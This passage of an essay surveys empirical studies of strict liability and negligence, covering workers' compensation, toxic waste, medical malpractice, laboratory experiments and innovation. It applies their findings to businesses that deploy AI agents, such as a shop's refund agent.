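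A few researchers have compared the two rules directly. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced injured workers' negligence suits with workers' compensation, which requires an employer to pay for accidents at work whether or not it was careless. James Chelius found in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback (1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose.

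A likely reason is that factory owners had more control over the danger than mine owners did. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine. Coal miners worked far apart with little supervision and were often paid by the ton, so much of their safety depended on how they chose to work, and compensation reduced what they and their families would lose if a risky shortcut injured them. Customers of a refund agent are more like the factory workers, since the shop controls nearly everything that goes wrong. Workers' compensation is also an imperfect test of strict liability, because it covers a fixed part of lost wages instead of the whole harm. Employers paid more often, but less each time than a successful lawsuit would have cost them.

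Some American states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste, while others required proof of negligence. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1999), Anna Alberini and David Austin compared the states' records. They found no simple fall in accidents and spills under strict liability, but they found signs that riskier work had moved to smaller firms, which have less to lose in court. This suggests that firms can avoid a strict rule. However, states with the worst pollution may have been the most likely to adopt strict liability, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

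Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found a similar pattern in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They estimated that the wish to escape liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A shop can't easily escape liability by handing its refund conversations to a separate company, because its customers bought from the shop and will blame it. A business whose agents mostly affect strangers could do so more easily, for example by having a contractor with little money run them.

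### What malpractice liability buys

Doctors and hospitals are liable for negligence, and American states have often limited what patients can recover. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

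*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) is one of the few studies that compare liability with no liability at all. American soldiers on active duty could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there could. The soldiers' hospital care cost about 5% less, and their health was no worse by any measure in the data.

Both studies suggest that liability changes what hospitals spend without necessarily making patients safer. Some of the extra tests protected the doctor more than the patient. A deployer that adds human review mainly to help its defense in court would be doing the same thing. Bernard Black and Zenon Zabinski found evidence that liability does improve safety in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). After five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005, preventable complications in hospitals became more common than in states without new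 caps. The results may differ because the researchers measured different outcomes. Deaths among heart patients depend on much besides care, whereas a sponge left in a patient, like an AI agent's false refund promise, is nearly always somebody's mistake.

The content of the negligence standard also matters. Frakes (2013) found that when several states began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom, treatment rates in those states moved towards the national average, closing 30% to 50% of the gap. Doctors adjusted to the new standard whether that meant more treatment or less. Deployers judged by common practice would probably also copy each other.

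### Laboratory experiments

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter changed the liability rule in a laboratory while keeping everything else the same. Their subjects chose how much to spend on avoiding accidents that would cost them money. In theory, strict liability and a correctly set negligence standard should have led to the same choices, but people stayed closer to the efficient level of care under negligence. Under negligence, people know what level of care to aim for, while under strict liability they have to work it out themselves. A large deployer with analysts would have less trouble with that than a student or a small shop.

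Vera Angelova and colleagues, in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), added a group that faced no liability. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more investment in safety than no liability did. But that group still invested much more than the theory predicted, so liability added less than expected. This gives the sceptics some support, although people in a laboratory may feel more concern for a stranger than managers do when they set a company's budget.

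*Laws and Norms* (2019), by Bruno Deffains, Romain Espinosa and Claude Fluet, reports the experiment that best fits the refund agent. Participants could choose actions that benefited themselves but might harm strangers. In some sessions the law was enforced so weakly that breaking it was still profitable. Liability made people behave better, and strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence. A rule may therefore do some good even where few victims claim, because people learn from it that they are responsible for the harm. It is uncertain whether this works on companies, since the manager who reads about the rule often doesn't set the testing budget.

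### Innovation

Liability can also change which products exist. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks, they may discourage a product that is safer overall. This could happen to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than clerks do, but less familiar ones.

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that at low and moderate levels of liability, firms with higher liability costs did more research on their products, but at very high levels they did less. The pattern comes from comparing industries that differ in many ways, so it is suggestive at best.

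In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall was largest in the fields where patients sue most. Doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents mistakes, and inventors supply it. Liability for payment fraud seems to be having a similar effect in Britain. Twelve of the 23 firms told Frontier Economics that they had used outside suppliers to fight scams, and one founder of a fraud-technology company said that investor presentations now mention the banks' liability. Making deployers liable for their agents' errors should likewise create demand for monitoring tools.

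Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), examined what happens when suppliers face liability. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers of such materials then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. The suppliers earned little from implants, so they lost little by leaving that market. A developer that earned little from pharmacies, but could owe millions for one wrong dose, might likewise forbid pharmacies to use its model.
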